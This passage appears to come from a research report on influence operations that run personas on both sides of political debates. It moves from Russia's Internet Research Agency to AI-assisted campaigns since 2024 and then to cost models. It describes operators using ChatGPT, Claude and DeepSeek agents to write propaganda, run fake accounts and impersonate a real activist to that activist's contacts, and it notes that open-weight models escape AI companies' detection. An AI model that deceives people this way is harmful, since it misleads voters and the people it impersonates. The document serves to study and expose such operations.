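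Iranian operators could also take one side consistently. *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) compared about 9 million tweets from Russian accounts with 1.1 million from Iranian ones and found that the Russian accounts favoured Trump while the Iranian ones opposed him. Before Twitter identified their sources, the two sets of accounts could easily have looked like one operator working both sides.

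### How even was the effort?

How evenly the agency worked both sides depends heavily on what one counts. Linvill and Warren (2018) sorted its English-language Twitter accounts into five main types based on their hashtags, cultural references, links, and the issues and candidates they supported. The types were right-wing trolls, left-wing trolls, imitation local news feeds, accounts that played hashtag word games, and accounts that spread news of invented crises. The right-wing accounts outnumbered the left-wing ones by more than two to one.

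| Measure | Left-leaning side | Right-leaning side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most active Facebook pages | 5 | 5 | Senate Intelligence Committee |
| Engagements (likes, shares, comments and reactions) with one leading page | 11.2 million ("Blacktivist") | 12.5 million ("Stop A.I.", short for "Stop All Invaders") | Senate Intelligence Committee |
| Accounts in the Black Lives Matter clusters | 22 | 7 | Arif and colleagues |
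| Left-wing and right-wing troll accounts on Twitter | About 230 | About 620 | Linvill and Warren |
| Tweets from those troll accounts | About 400,000 | About 660,000 | Linvill and Warren |

The Facebook pages split evenly when sorted by the themes that the committee lists for each. The pages on the left include two for Black Americans and one each for Muslims, Latinos and gay and transgender people. Those on the right cover immigration, patriotism, Texas, Southern culture and conservative Christianity. The two campaigns differed in that the left one addressed a collection of separate communities and gave one of them far more attention than the rest. The committee found that the agency targeted no group of Americans more than Black Americans: over 66% of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and 96% of its YouTube content concerned racial issues or police brutality.

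Counting accounts exaggerates the gap between right and left on Twitter. The average left-wing account posted about 1,700 tweets, compared with about 1,100 for a right-wing one, so the right's advantage in tweets was closer to 1.6 to one. The lists behind these counts also contain some mistakes. Linvill and Warren had earlier helped journalists find four real people with no connection to the agency on a list that Congress published.

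The 22 and 7 accounts in the Black Lives Matter data point the other way, but they are an even less suitable measure of balance. Stewart and colleagues took the larger number of retweets on the left as a sign that the agency had infiltrated that side more deeply. But in *Acting the Part*, the same three researchers concluded that their data could not support any numerical comparison between the sides. They had collected only tweets about shootings, and Twitter's list was incomplete. Twitter had also suspended more accounts since then, especially on the right, but the researchers could not tell whether those belonged to the agency.

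In *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign*, Badawy, Addawood and colleagues (2018) collected more than 13 million election-related tweets from 2016 and classified users as liberal or conservative by the news sites they shared and the people they retweeted. Conservatives who had retweeted accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency produced about eight times as many tweets as liberals who had done so. This gap describes the users who spread the agency's posts and does not show how the agency divided its own work. The agency's right-wing accounts wrote mainly about refugees, terrorism and Islam, while its left-wing accounts wrote mainly about the police and school shootings.

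These studies disagree partly because they covered different arguments, and partly because some counted the agency's accounts or tweets while others counted the response to them. No single ratio describes the whole operation. Even if the agency put more effort into one side, its aim could still have been division, because that side may have responded better.

### Division or a favoured candidate

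American officials often described the operation as an attempt to divide the country. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing *Social Media Influence in the 2016 US Elections* (2017), Mark Warner, the committee's Democratic vice chairman, warned that Russian operatives wanted "to set us against ourselves". The agency's internal instructions support this reading. According to the indictment, managers told employees to create "political intensity" by supporting radical groups, people unhappy with social and economic conditions, and opposition movements. A former employee said the goal was to turn Americans against their own government, and that the American section was forbidden to promote Russia or Vladimir Putin.

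A team led by Renée DiResta, working for the Senate committee, found that only 6% of the agency's tweets, 7% of its Facebook posts and 18% of its Instagram posts mentioned Trump or Hillary Clinton by name.

Division does not seem to have been the only aim, though. DiResta's team found no pro-Clinton content, even from the left-wing personas, although Clinton was Trump's main opponent and millions of real Democrats were arguing for her. The left-wing accounts attacked her and promoted Bernie Sanders, her rival for the Democratic nomination, or Jill Stein of the Green Party. The right-wing accounts also attacked her, and mostly supported Trump. An internal instruction told employees to criticise Clinton and every other candidate except Sanders and Trump.

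The two sides also received different advice about voting. Philip Howard, who led another of the committee's research teams, found that the agency encouraged conservatives to support Trump while urging other voters to boycott the election, vote for someone other than Clinton or become cynical about politics. Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin found similar messages in the agency's Facebook advertisements, but no comparable attempt to keep right-wing voters at home.

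In the election, the left-wing accounts acted more like infiltrators than a genuine opposing side. They joined communities that mostly disliked Trump, earned trust by sharing their concerns, and then discouraged support for the one candidate who could beat him. A spike in activity on 6 October 2016 may be an example. The agency posted nearly 18,000 tweets that day, with a marked increase from its left-wing accounts, and the next day WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman. Linvill and Warren suspect the agency was rousing Sanders's supporters in advance, but they are guessing from the timing, and the committee reports no established link.

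The committee concluded that the agency was trying to harm Clinton and help Trump at the Kremlin's direction. It also warned against reading too much into the small share of posts that named a candidate, because operators used harmless material to build trust before delivering the message they cared about. It cited a Facebook page called "Army of Jesus", which published a false claim about Clinton and the Pledge of Allegiance in the middle of a week of religious encouragement. The warning is reasonable, but the argument should not rely on it too heavily, because almost any volume of unrelated posts could count as preparation for something else. The internal instructions and the complete lack of pro-Clinton posts are better evidence of a preference.

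The agency's preference for Trump alone does not easily explain why it encouraged people to impeach him after the election. Its activity rose by 59% on Facebook, 52% on Twitter and 238% on Instagram. Left-wing accounts that had spent the campaign undermining Clinton now promoted the anti-Trump hashtags #Resist and #Impeach45. Right-wing accounts attacked the FBI and the football players who knelt during the national anthem to protest against police violence.

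The best explanation for both periods is that the agency had a lasting aim of deepening American divisions and, during the campaign, a strong preference about who should win. These aims were usually compatible, since a post that made Black voters angrier at the police and more cynical about politics could serve both. They conflicted over Clinton. A purely divisive operation would have had some accounts support her, but the agency followed its preference about the election instead.

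### Who staffed each side

The surviving accounts of the agency describe its workforce in some detail but do not divide it by political side or mention separate left-wing and right-wing desks. A 2015 magazine report put the total staff at about 400, working 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms. The American section, which the agency called the "translator project", had more than 80 employees by July 2016. Day and night shifts let them post during American waking hours, and managers gave them lists of American holidays. The departments that former employees mention are organised by platform, language or task.

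The timing of the tweets suggests that the sides shared staff. Linvill noticed that the agency would tweet from its left-wing accounts in one hour and its right-wing accounts in the next, depending on the news. He took this as a sign that one organisation was moving its workers wherever it needed them. Two specialised teams on different schedules could also have produced this pattern, but a manager would still have had to coordinate them.

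Leaked documents from 2014 set each employee a target of ten Twitter accounts and 50 tweets a day. At that rate, the smaller side's 230 or so left-wing accounts would have occupied roughly 23 people if all were active at once, and fewer if not. Those people would also have had other work, since the documents required each employee to run six Facebook accounts as well. The targets may have been different in the American section, where the work required good English and a feel for American arguments.

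Playing an American convincingly took skill. Applicants to the Facebook department had to pass a test of their English and their ability to comment on American politics. The agency had employees study tens of thousands of comments by real Americans to learn how people argued online, and it penalised those who recycled old posts. Someone who had learned to sound like a Texan gun owner could not immediately pass as a Black activist from Chicago. Arif and colleagues suspect that employees worked from a shared guide to each type of persona, since accounts of the same type closely resembled one another, but that they improvised within it as the news changed.

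## Operations since 2024 that used AI on both sides

The Internet Research Agency had to train its staff to imitate each side. Since 2024, some operators have left the wording to language models. AI companies, platforms and American officials have described a few cases in which one operator used a model to write for both sides. In most of these, people still made the important decisions. The clearest exception is a network run by the Israeli company IntelEye, which says it was doing research.

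### Writing both sides with ChatGPT

The earliest case was an Iranian operation that OpenAI banned in August 2024. It was writing articles for five websites posing as progressive and conservative news outlets. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, the operators also wrote short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives.

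The operators produced some of these comments by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other users' posts. The original posts already had the right tone, so this avoided most of the study that the Internet Research Agency required of its employees.

Personas from opposing camps do not necessarily argue opposite positions. The topics included the war in Gaza and Israel's presence at the Olympic Games. An Iranian operator could have had fake progressives and fake conservatives criticise Israel for different reasons. Similarly, the Russian agency's left-wing personas never supported Clinton.

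OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) notes that Microsoft had already reported some of the websites under the name Storm-2035. Meta later confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes the operators returning after the ban and prompting ChatGPT in Persian for more batches of comments, which they posted on X while posing as residents of the countries they targeted.

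The evidence of two-sided writing is firmer for the tariff network, Uncle Spam, which OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta. In the Russian case, Linvill had only the timing of tweets to suggest that the two sides shared staff. OpenAI had the requests themselves, which are about the most direct evidence possible of a common author.

The operators may not have put equal effort into the two sides, though. When they built personas, they concentrated on American veterans who criticised the Trump administration, and they made a "Veterans for Justice" logo for one Bluesky account. OpenAI describes no similar group of pro-administration personas. It also gives no count of posts for and against tariffs, so the pro-tariff posts could have been half of the output or only a small part of it.

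The operators also asked for code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for help working out people's characteristics and affiliations. An operator could use such data to find members of each camp, but OpenAI does not know what these operators did with it. Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said that some of the Chinese operations it found combined influence with social engineering and surveillance, according to WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Some Uncle Spam accounts had thousands of followers, but those followers rarely responded to the posts and may have been fake.

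OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025), published at the same time, describes another Chinese case. The operators wrote comments for TikTok and X that either praised or criticised the closure of USAID, the American government's foreign aid agency. On other subjects they took one side, attacking a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party and falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment, of appearing in a pornographic film.

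These operators faked whole conversations by posting from one account, often created just for that purpose, and replying from others. ChatGPT wrote the subtitles for a TikTok video titled "Shutting down #USAID is just the #BEGINNING!", the channel's name, and every comment visible under the video in OpenAI's screenshot. The operators also posted dozens of comments against the Taiwanese game, then a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash.

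An operator could use this method to stage both sides of an argument in one thread. OpenAI does not report that the opposing comments on USAID appeared in the same thread, so they may have been posted under separate posts.

Both positions on the closure of USAID could have been useful to China. Praising it meant welcoming the end of a rival's aid programme, while criticising it could make the United States look unreliable. OpenAI considered all the operation's topics closely aligned with China's strategic interests. The operators could therefore have argued both sides without caring much whether Americans became more divided.

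People were still running the operation, and they used ChatGPT to draft what seem to be internal performance reviews. One review described how they had set up the operation. One user told the model that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, which OpenAI could not confirm. Some of the work was careless. For example, an account with a Korean name commented in Urdu.

Two of the TikTok videos received a combined 25,000 likes, and posts by the main X account typically got about 10,000 views. The two Facebook Pages had no followers. Since the network had written many of the comments under its popular posts, some of the likes and views were probably fake too. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale if the engagement was real, and lower if most of it was fake.

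### One news story in opposite versions

A French advertising agency automated far more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how operators used Claude, through a customer account traced to the agency LKM Company, to fill about 70 fake news websites. They made each site look like an independent local newsroom, with articles credited to invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the stories and spread them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

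Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others that journalists had published elsewhere. Anthropic found that the operators repeatedly had Claude rewrite one story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. They also added politics to stories that had none and moved stories into unrelated regions without their original context. The operators requested every answer in the same format so that software could publish the articles in bulk.

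This operation's content production was highly automated, but Anthropic does not describe an agent making decisions about the campaign. The operators chose the slant for each national audience, and there is no sign that Claude changed its approach in response to readers.

According to Anthropic, the network changed its political stance depending on who was paying. If so, LKM is a rare documented example of one firm serving clients with opposing aims. But Anthropic could not confirm who commissioned the content and did not name any pair of opposing clients. The operators also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings. A business that earned money from visitors might publish left-wing and right-wing versions of the same story without any political client, much as the Balkan content farms sought clicks during Australia's 2019 election.

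The network targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo in particular, so the left-wing and right-wing versions could often have gone to different countries. If French readers got the left-wing version and Americans the right-wing one, the operator would have written both sides without running both sides of either country's debate.

The network mostly took one side in the dispute that Anthropic examined most closely. Its 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic thinks one or more customers may have had a stake in that conflict, but it found no evidence that a government directed the work. The Congo articles were less than 4% of the total, so the network may have consisted of a few paid campaigns and a large amount of filler.

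On 11 September 2025 the network's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for each region. The sites also shared hosting, which let Anthropic connect them to one operator. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and says that it acted before the network could build a real audience. But the network had probably been active for at least four months by then, because most of its fake accounts dated from June and July 2025 and Anthropic's report covers operations that it disrupted from December onward.

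### Fake accounts from the surveillance industry

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence tools. The account's operators were building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. They had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas meant to pass as supporters or opponents of the Iranian government. The operation also involved more than 255 synthetic accounts. Anthropic suspects that the operators wanted to create fake accounts in bulk "to work both sides of the conflict".

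The operators may have wanted to collect information rather than persuade anyone. In 2023 Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, reported on a leaked S2T brochure that offered fake accounts for infiltrating private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. A company that collects information on a government's supporters and its opponents needs convincing personas in both camps.

At least some of the posts may instead have been training data. The platform sorted people by political leaning, and software that has to distinguish supporters from opponents needs examples of both. Anthropic listed the fake handles as part of a "synthetic training corpus". It did not think that anyone had used them in an operation, so the case shows at most preparation for two-sided work.

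IntelEye, founded in Tel Aviv in 2023 by former employees of the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group, deployed agents on real platforms. A New York Times investigation by Frenkel and colleagues brought its network to public attention, and *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) reprints much of the investigation. An unnamed American security official told the newspaper that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to posts and comments about Israel's October 2026 election, and posted content both for and against Netanyahu.

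IntelEye denies that it runs influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026). The company used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Sellek said that the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful.

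The official and Sellek disagree about the network's purpose and about whether agents created the accounts or the company bought them. They agree that agents ran many fake accounts and commented on live platforms. Even if this was research, readers could have mistaken the comments for the opinions of Israeli voters.

Posting for and against Netanyahu fits the research explanation reasonably well. A company testing whether agents can run accounts has no need to favour a candidate, and balanced posts would reduce the risk of helping one. But an operator trying to inflame the election might post the same things, and so might a company preparing a demonstration for clients in both camps. These explanations are hard to tell apart without the posts themselves or evidence of a client.

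Sellek's figures also qualify American officials' claim to the Times that agents handled every stage of these campaigns. If IntelEye bought the accounts, people carried out at least one important stage. Nine in ten of those accounts did not work, which fits Meta's view that getting usable accounts is harder to automate than writing.

IntelEye was using an open-weight model, so no AI company could have spotted this network from its prompts. The official said social media companies and American intelligence noticed it instead.

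### Automated operations that took one side

Operators have used similar technology to push a single position. The operators of the influence-for-hire network that Meta traced to Israel called their automated commenting "Mother-Child" because clusters of fake accounts boosted a smaller number of main accounts. They criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections and aimed a few bots at New York's mayoral campaign. For each country where Meta reports which side the content took, it reports only one side.

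This network and IntelEye's should count as separate cases unless better evidence connects them. Both came from Israel and had roughly 1,000 working accounts, but Meta does not name IntelEye or list Israel among the targeted countries. Meta also thinks this network worked for several clients, whereas IntelEye describes its own as an internal research project.

Meta's report also covers an Iranian network of 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts, tagged journalists and politicians, criticized Republicans, and posted about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, according to Meta.

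*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* cites officials and researchers who describe an Iranian campaign with nearly 80,000 followers. It used the same kind of personas as the network Meta reported, shared its politics and tagged journalists in the same way, so the two are very probably the same network. The officials and researchers say that agents generated and ran the accounts, whereas Meta says only that some of the content was AI-generated.

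American intelligence may have had information that Meta lacked, or Meta may have chosen not to publish what it knew. Still, the network was small enough for people to run without agents. At the Internet Research Agency's quota of ten Twitter accounts per employee, four people could have run 35 accounts. The case is weak evidence that agents can gain followers without human help, though it is good evidence that AI-assisted personas can gain them.

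Anthropic found more automation in some one-sided operations than in LKM's. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program that requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Another program scheduled the finished videos for YouTube well in advance. All the content supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, or attacked its opponents.

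An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, used a shared agent with its own long-term memory. The agent could keep producing content without someone directing each session. Its operators also had it read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, imitate the activist, and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know an AI was involved.

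This operation attacked both the Iranian government and the monarchists who want to replace it, while promoting a third position, that of the operators' own group. Someone who counted only its targets might classify it as two-sided. Similarly, one operator in Kenya had Claude write batches of 50 tweets on two themes that both helped the government. Some tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others predicted that the opposition coalition would break up.

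The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to promote a minister and to advertise retail brands. The template could presumably be used to promote the minister's opponents as well. Whether an operation supports both sides seems to depend mainly on what its operator or client wants.

Chinese operators have differed even on the same subject. A year after Uncle Spam, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) described accounts, probably in China, that wrote comments and drew cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy. The operators specified that the content should include only Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Nothing suggests that the same people ran Uncle Spam.

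### The Israeli and American elections of 2026

Reporters found plenty of AI-made political content around Israel's general election on 27 October 2026 and the US midterms a week later. Apart from the IntelEye case, they found little evidence of a single operator arguing both sides.

The best-known foreign campaign in the United States was one-sided. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes fake celebrity videos against the Democrats, which American intelligence attributed to Russia. Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that all three countries were active online around the midterms and that Russia was the most aggressive. Officials feared that foreign operators would use AI to plan large campaigns against the elections, but it was unclear whether any were doing so.

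The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that dozens of bots originally created to undermine the Iranian government were now supporting Netanyahu's Likud party. *Bots, deepfakes and surveillance* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post, reports that both political camps were also spreading AI-generated videos. Voters would have seen artificial content from both sides, but real opponents had made it for their own purposes.

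*Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) draws on an investigation by the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute. It describes foreign personas posing as Israelis who hated the left, the right, Arabs or the ultra-Orthodox. One of them, Rebecca Elia, was presented as a 34-year-old woman who hated Netanyahu. The account had 45 Facebook friends in common with Feuer, and its posts received hundreds of likes and shares.

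Several countries run networks of fake personas in Israel, and most of these networks attacked the right-wing government, so personas on opposite sides could belong to different operators. A successful fake Israeli persona may also have been written without AI, by a person with good Hebrew.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main cases. The entries on human direction are judgements based on what companies and officials have described, so some operations may have been more automated than they appear.

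| Operation | Positions taken | Human direction | Scale and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035, Iran | Progressive and conservative personas; opposition on specific issues less clear | People requested articles and comments | Five websites and 13 social media accounts in the 2024 case |
| Uncle Spam, China | For and against tariffs | People requested the posts, often for both camps in one session | Category Two; few likes or reposts |
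| Sneer Review, China | For and against closing USAID; one-sided on other subjects | People requested posts and replies | Low Category Three if engagement was real |
| LKM Company, France | Opposite versions of the same stories; mostly one-sided on Congo | People set the slant; software produced articles in bulk | About 70 sites and 8,913 articles; Category Two |
| S2T, Israel and Singapore | Personas for and against the Iranian government | People built the system; use of the personas unproven | More than 255 synthetic accounts; no known audience |
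| IntelEye, Israel | For and against Netanyahu | Agents ran accounts that people had supplied, by the company's account | About 1,000 working accounts; little success, according to the company |
| Meta's influence-for-hire network, Israel | One direction in each country where Meta gives one | People ran the campaigns; automated accounts commented | About 248,000 Instagram followers, some possibly fake |
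| Iranian network posing as Americans | Mainly anti-Republican | Disputed: agents, according to the Times's sources; some AI-generated content, according to Meta | About 79,400 Instagram followers |

The two networks with the most followers are both one-sided. This may reflect when investigators intervened. OpenAI thought Sneer Review was still in its infancy, while Meta's networks had gained their followers before Meta removed them. Arguing both sides could also make it harder to build an audience, since people who follow a persona for its opinions don't want the opposite ones, but an operator can keep followers from seeing the contradiction by giving each side its own accounts.

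### What takedown reports leave out

These reports cannot show how common two-sided operations are. Suppose that a share *p* of all influence operations is two-sided, and that investigators catch two-sided operations with probability *d*<sub>2</sub> and one-sided ones with probability *d*<sub>1</sub>. The two-sided share of the operations they catch is

*p* *d*<sub>2</sub> / [*p* *d*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*) *d*<sub>1</sub>].

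The share of two-sided operations can't be worked out from a count of takedowns, because nobody knows what fraction of each kind investigators catch. Suppose one operation in five is two-sided. If investigators catch a quarter of those and half of the others, one in nine of the operations they catch will be two-sided. If they catch half of the two-sided operations and a quarter of the others, the figure will be one in three.

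Investigators can also find a two-sided operation without noticing that it has two sides. If an operator kept left-wing and right-wing accounts apart, and a platform had an independent 60% chance of finding each group, it would find both groups 36% of the time and only one 48% of the time. About 57% of the operations it found would look one-sided. If the groups shared accounts or equipment, the platform would be more likely to find both, so the error should be smaller when operators are careless.

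AI companies have an advantage here because a customer may request both sides from the same account, as the Uncle Spam operators did. But a company sees only the people who use its own models, and it usually can't follow the content once they publish it. Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation when the operation goes live, and then relies on public information and other companies' data. A company may also ban the account before the operation has an audience. Low reach in these reports can mean that the operators failed, that the company banned the account early, or that nobody could see what happened after publication.

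Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel examples it found, rather than typical misuse. An operator who does something unusual, such as rewriting a story in opposite directions, might therefore be more likely to appear in a public report. Operators who use a chatbot to polish a few dozen ordinary comments may never appear in one, even if there are many such operators.

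The published cases are not fully independent. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on Uncle Spam. OpenAI's tips led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator and Meta to the Russian network with a fake research institute. Shared leads help companies remove networks, but they also mean several companies can keep finding the same kinds of operation while all overlooking another.

Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, tracks inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X. From 2024 to 2026, it found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major increase, and the accounts' volume of posts fell by half. The company thinks operators are reusing old accounts for new campaigns and have not widely adopted agents to create new ones.

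These figures are evidence against the idea that agents have already flooded X with new Russian and Chinese accounts. They do not rule out better-hidden accounts, which Two Six Technologies would also have trouble counting, and they provide little evidence about Iran or private companies such as IntelEye, whose agents ran accounts on several platforms.

Even detecting every operation would not show how many argued both sides, because companies rarely record which side each post takes. Meta does not need to, because its policy does not depend on content. For example, it does not name the parties that the Israeli network supported in Togo and Gabon. Of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, only LKM's clearly involved opposite versions of the same story. None of the nine shorter case studies in Meta's August report describes an operator arguing both sides of one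 dispute. These counts include only what the companies chose to mention, so they could miss a second side that an investigator thought unimportant.

Researchers could estimate the balance in the Russian agency's vaccine tweets because they had the tweets. The reports on Uncle Spam, Sneer Review and IntelEye provide no comparable count. LKM's articles may be the best opportunity for such a count, since Anthropic has made the full list of sites available separately. Someone with copies of the articles could match the versions of each story, then record which way each one leaned and which country it was written for. That would show how often the network showed the same public both sides of an argument.

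## What the second side costs

The budgets of covert influence operations rarely become public. The Internet Research Agency's did, through American court filings, but they do not separate spending on left-wing work from spending on right-wing work. An estimate of what a second side costs therefore has to start from what any such network needs.

### A simple cost model

The operator pays once for setup, which means hiring and training human staff, or writing software and choosing personas for agents. The other costs recur every day. The operation needs accounts, replacements for those that platforms remove, network addresses to run them from, and content. Somebody also has to supervise, which includes choosing topics, checking the work and fixing whatever breaks.

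For one side of a debate, the daily cost is

*C* = *S*/*D* + *N* × (*a*/*T* + *g*) + *m* × *c* + *h* × *w*

The first term is the setup cost *S* spread over a campaign of *D* days. The second is the cost of running *N* accounts, each of which costs *a* to replace, lasts *T* days on average and needs a network address costing *g* a day. The third is the cost of writing *m* posts a day at *c* each. The last is the cost of *h* hours of supervision at an hourly wage of *w*.

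The cost of accounts depends on their lifespan as much as on their price. If an operator runs 100 accounts that cost $1 each and last 50 days, it loses about two a day and spends about $2 a day replacing them. If platforms cut the lifespan to 25 days, the replacement cost doubles to about $4 a day.

The marginal cost of the second side is the cost of running both sides minus the cost of running one:

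*C*(both) − *C*(one)

Adding a second side can cost more or less than that side's own accounts and posts, because it can change the cost of the first side. Running both sides is cheaper than running two separate networks if they share software or a supervisor, but more expensive if they expose each other.

An operator could instead split an existing network between the two camps. This costs little more, but it leaves the first side with half as many accounts and posts.

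### Why the second side was expensive with human staff

The Internet Research Agency was part of a wider Russian programme, Project Lakhta. FBI agent David Holt's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against the programme's chief accountant reports that the programme spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of the agency puts the budget for September 2016 at over $1.25 million. These totals include work aimed at Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, so the American operation cost less.

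Little of the money seems to have gone to advertising or accounts. The programme's proposed budget for the first half of 2018 was more than $10 million. According to Holt, the accountant's submissions for those months included about $60,000 for advertisements on Facebook, $6,000 for advertisements on Instagram, and $18,000 for "bloggers" and for developing Twitter accounts. Together these amounts are less than 1% of the proposed budget. The complaint does not give the share spent on pay. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites a 2014 press report that put the agency's budget at $10 million, with half set aside for cash payments, which were probably wages for its roughly 600 employees.

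When people write the posts, adding a second side takes more writers or more of their time, and the writers have to know the other community. The agency wrote some of this knowledge down. In October 2017, one member warned colleagues not to use headlines from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, in liberal groups, or headlines from The Washington Post or BuzzFeed in conservative ones. The member also advised on when each audience was awake. Such advice helps, but an employee still has to write a convincing post.

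The agency may not have needed two full teams. Holt describes three Twitter accounts that the operators created for conservative audiences around 4 September 2017, and two that they created for liberal audiences over the next two days. If the same employees ran both sets, the wage bill would not have risen, but they would have had less time for each side. For the same output, the second side still took about as much labour as the first.

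### What a model saves on writing

Musser estimated in 2023 how much a language model would save an operator on short social media posts. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reports about the agency and a related Russian outfit. On those figures, a human-written post costs between 6 cents and $1.91, averaging 44 cents. A model would generate a post of about 40 tokens (pieces of words) for between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

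Musser thought most operators would still have a person check each post. Suppose a person can review drafts *α* times as fast as they can write posts, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable. With *w* now the writer's hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour and *IC* the cost of generating a draft, the model saves money when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

Generating a draft costs so little compared with the reviewer's time that using a model saves money roughly when *α* > 1/*p*, where *α* is how many times faster a person reviews than writes and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. Someone who reviews four times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Musser did not know *α* for propagandists, so he assumed values from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers who used AI. On average, the model broke even when about 25% of its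 drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. At 75%, it cut the cost of content by about two-thirds and saved roughly $3 million over 10 million posts. The estimated savings ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mainly because little is known about wages and output.

These results carry over to a second side only if the model can write for the second community and the reviewer can judge its drafts. The usable share *p* depends on the task as well as the model, so it could be high for one camp and low for the other. The reviewer also has to recognise posts that would give the persona away. An operator who knows only one camp will either review the other side's drafts slowly or let bad ones through.

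Musser also asked whether AI companies could cancel the saving by banning operators, who would then lose time opening new accounts. If the operators' only alternative were human writers, a company would have to detect about 4% of outputs to make its model not worth using. But if operators could switch to an open-weight model with 70% of its drafts usable instead of 75%, bans could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

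Crude text was already cheap without language models. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* mentions a 2022 study in which ten euros bought about 200 fake comments, or roughly five cents each. Language models make it cheaper to produce text that fits a persona and responds to a conversation.

### One website before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a real operation before and after it began using a language model. DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian campaign. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. From 20 September it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could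 date the change because the text stopped matching its sources and some articles accidentally included notes from the model.

They compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. It had slowed down in the two months just before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase.

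The range of topics grew too. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and measured how widely each article spread across them. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site also covered guns and crime more, even after the researchers adjusted for its extra coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To test persuasiveness, they took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed American adults articles from this set. The analysis included 880 adults. Both the copied and the rewritten articles made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the website equally credible with copied and rewritten articles.

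This is good evidence that a working propaganda site can produce more with AI without becoming less convincing, but weaker evidence about cost. DC Weekly had been copying other people's articles, which takes hardly any writers, so the saving cannot have come mainly from wages. Wack and colleagues do not know what the site spent and cannot rule out that its operators changed something else at the same time. They also found that the model scored articles for importance, so it may have sped up the choice of stories as well as the writing.

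The change in sources matters more for a second side, because a site that rewrites can start from almost any article, while a site that copies needs articles that already have the right slant. In leaked instructions, DC Weekly told the model to favour Republicans and Donald Trump and to portray Democrats and Joe Biden negatively. An operator could reverse that instruction and get a version for the other camp from the same source, much as LKM did when it had Claude rewrite stories in opposite directions. The second version would take one more request to the model.

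### What a model does not make cheaper

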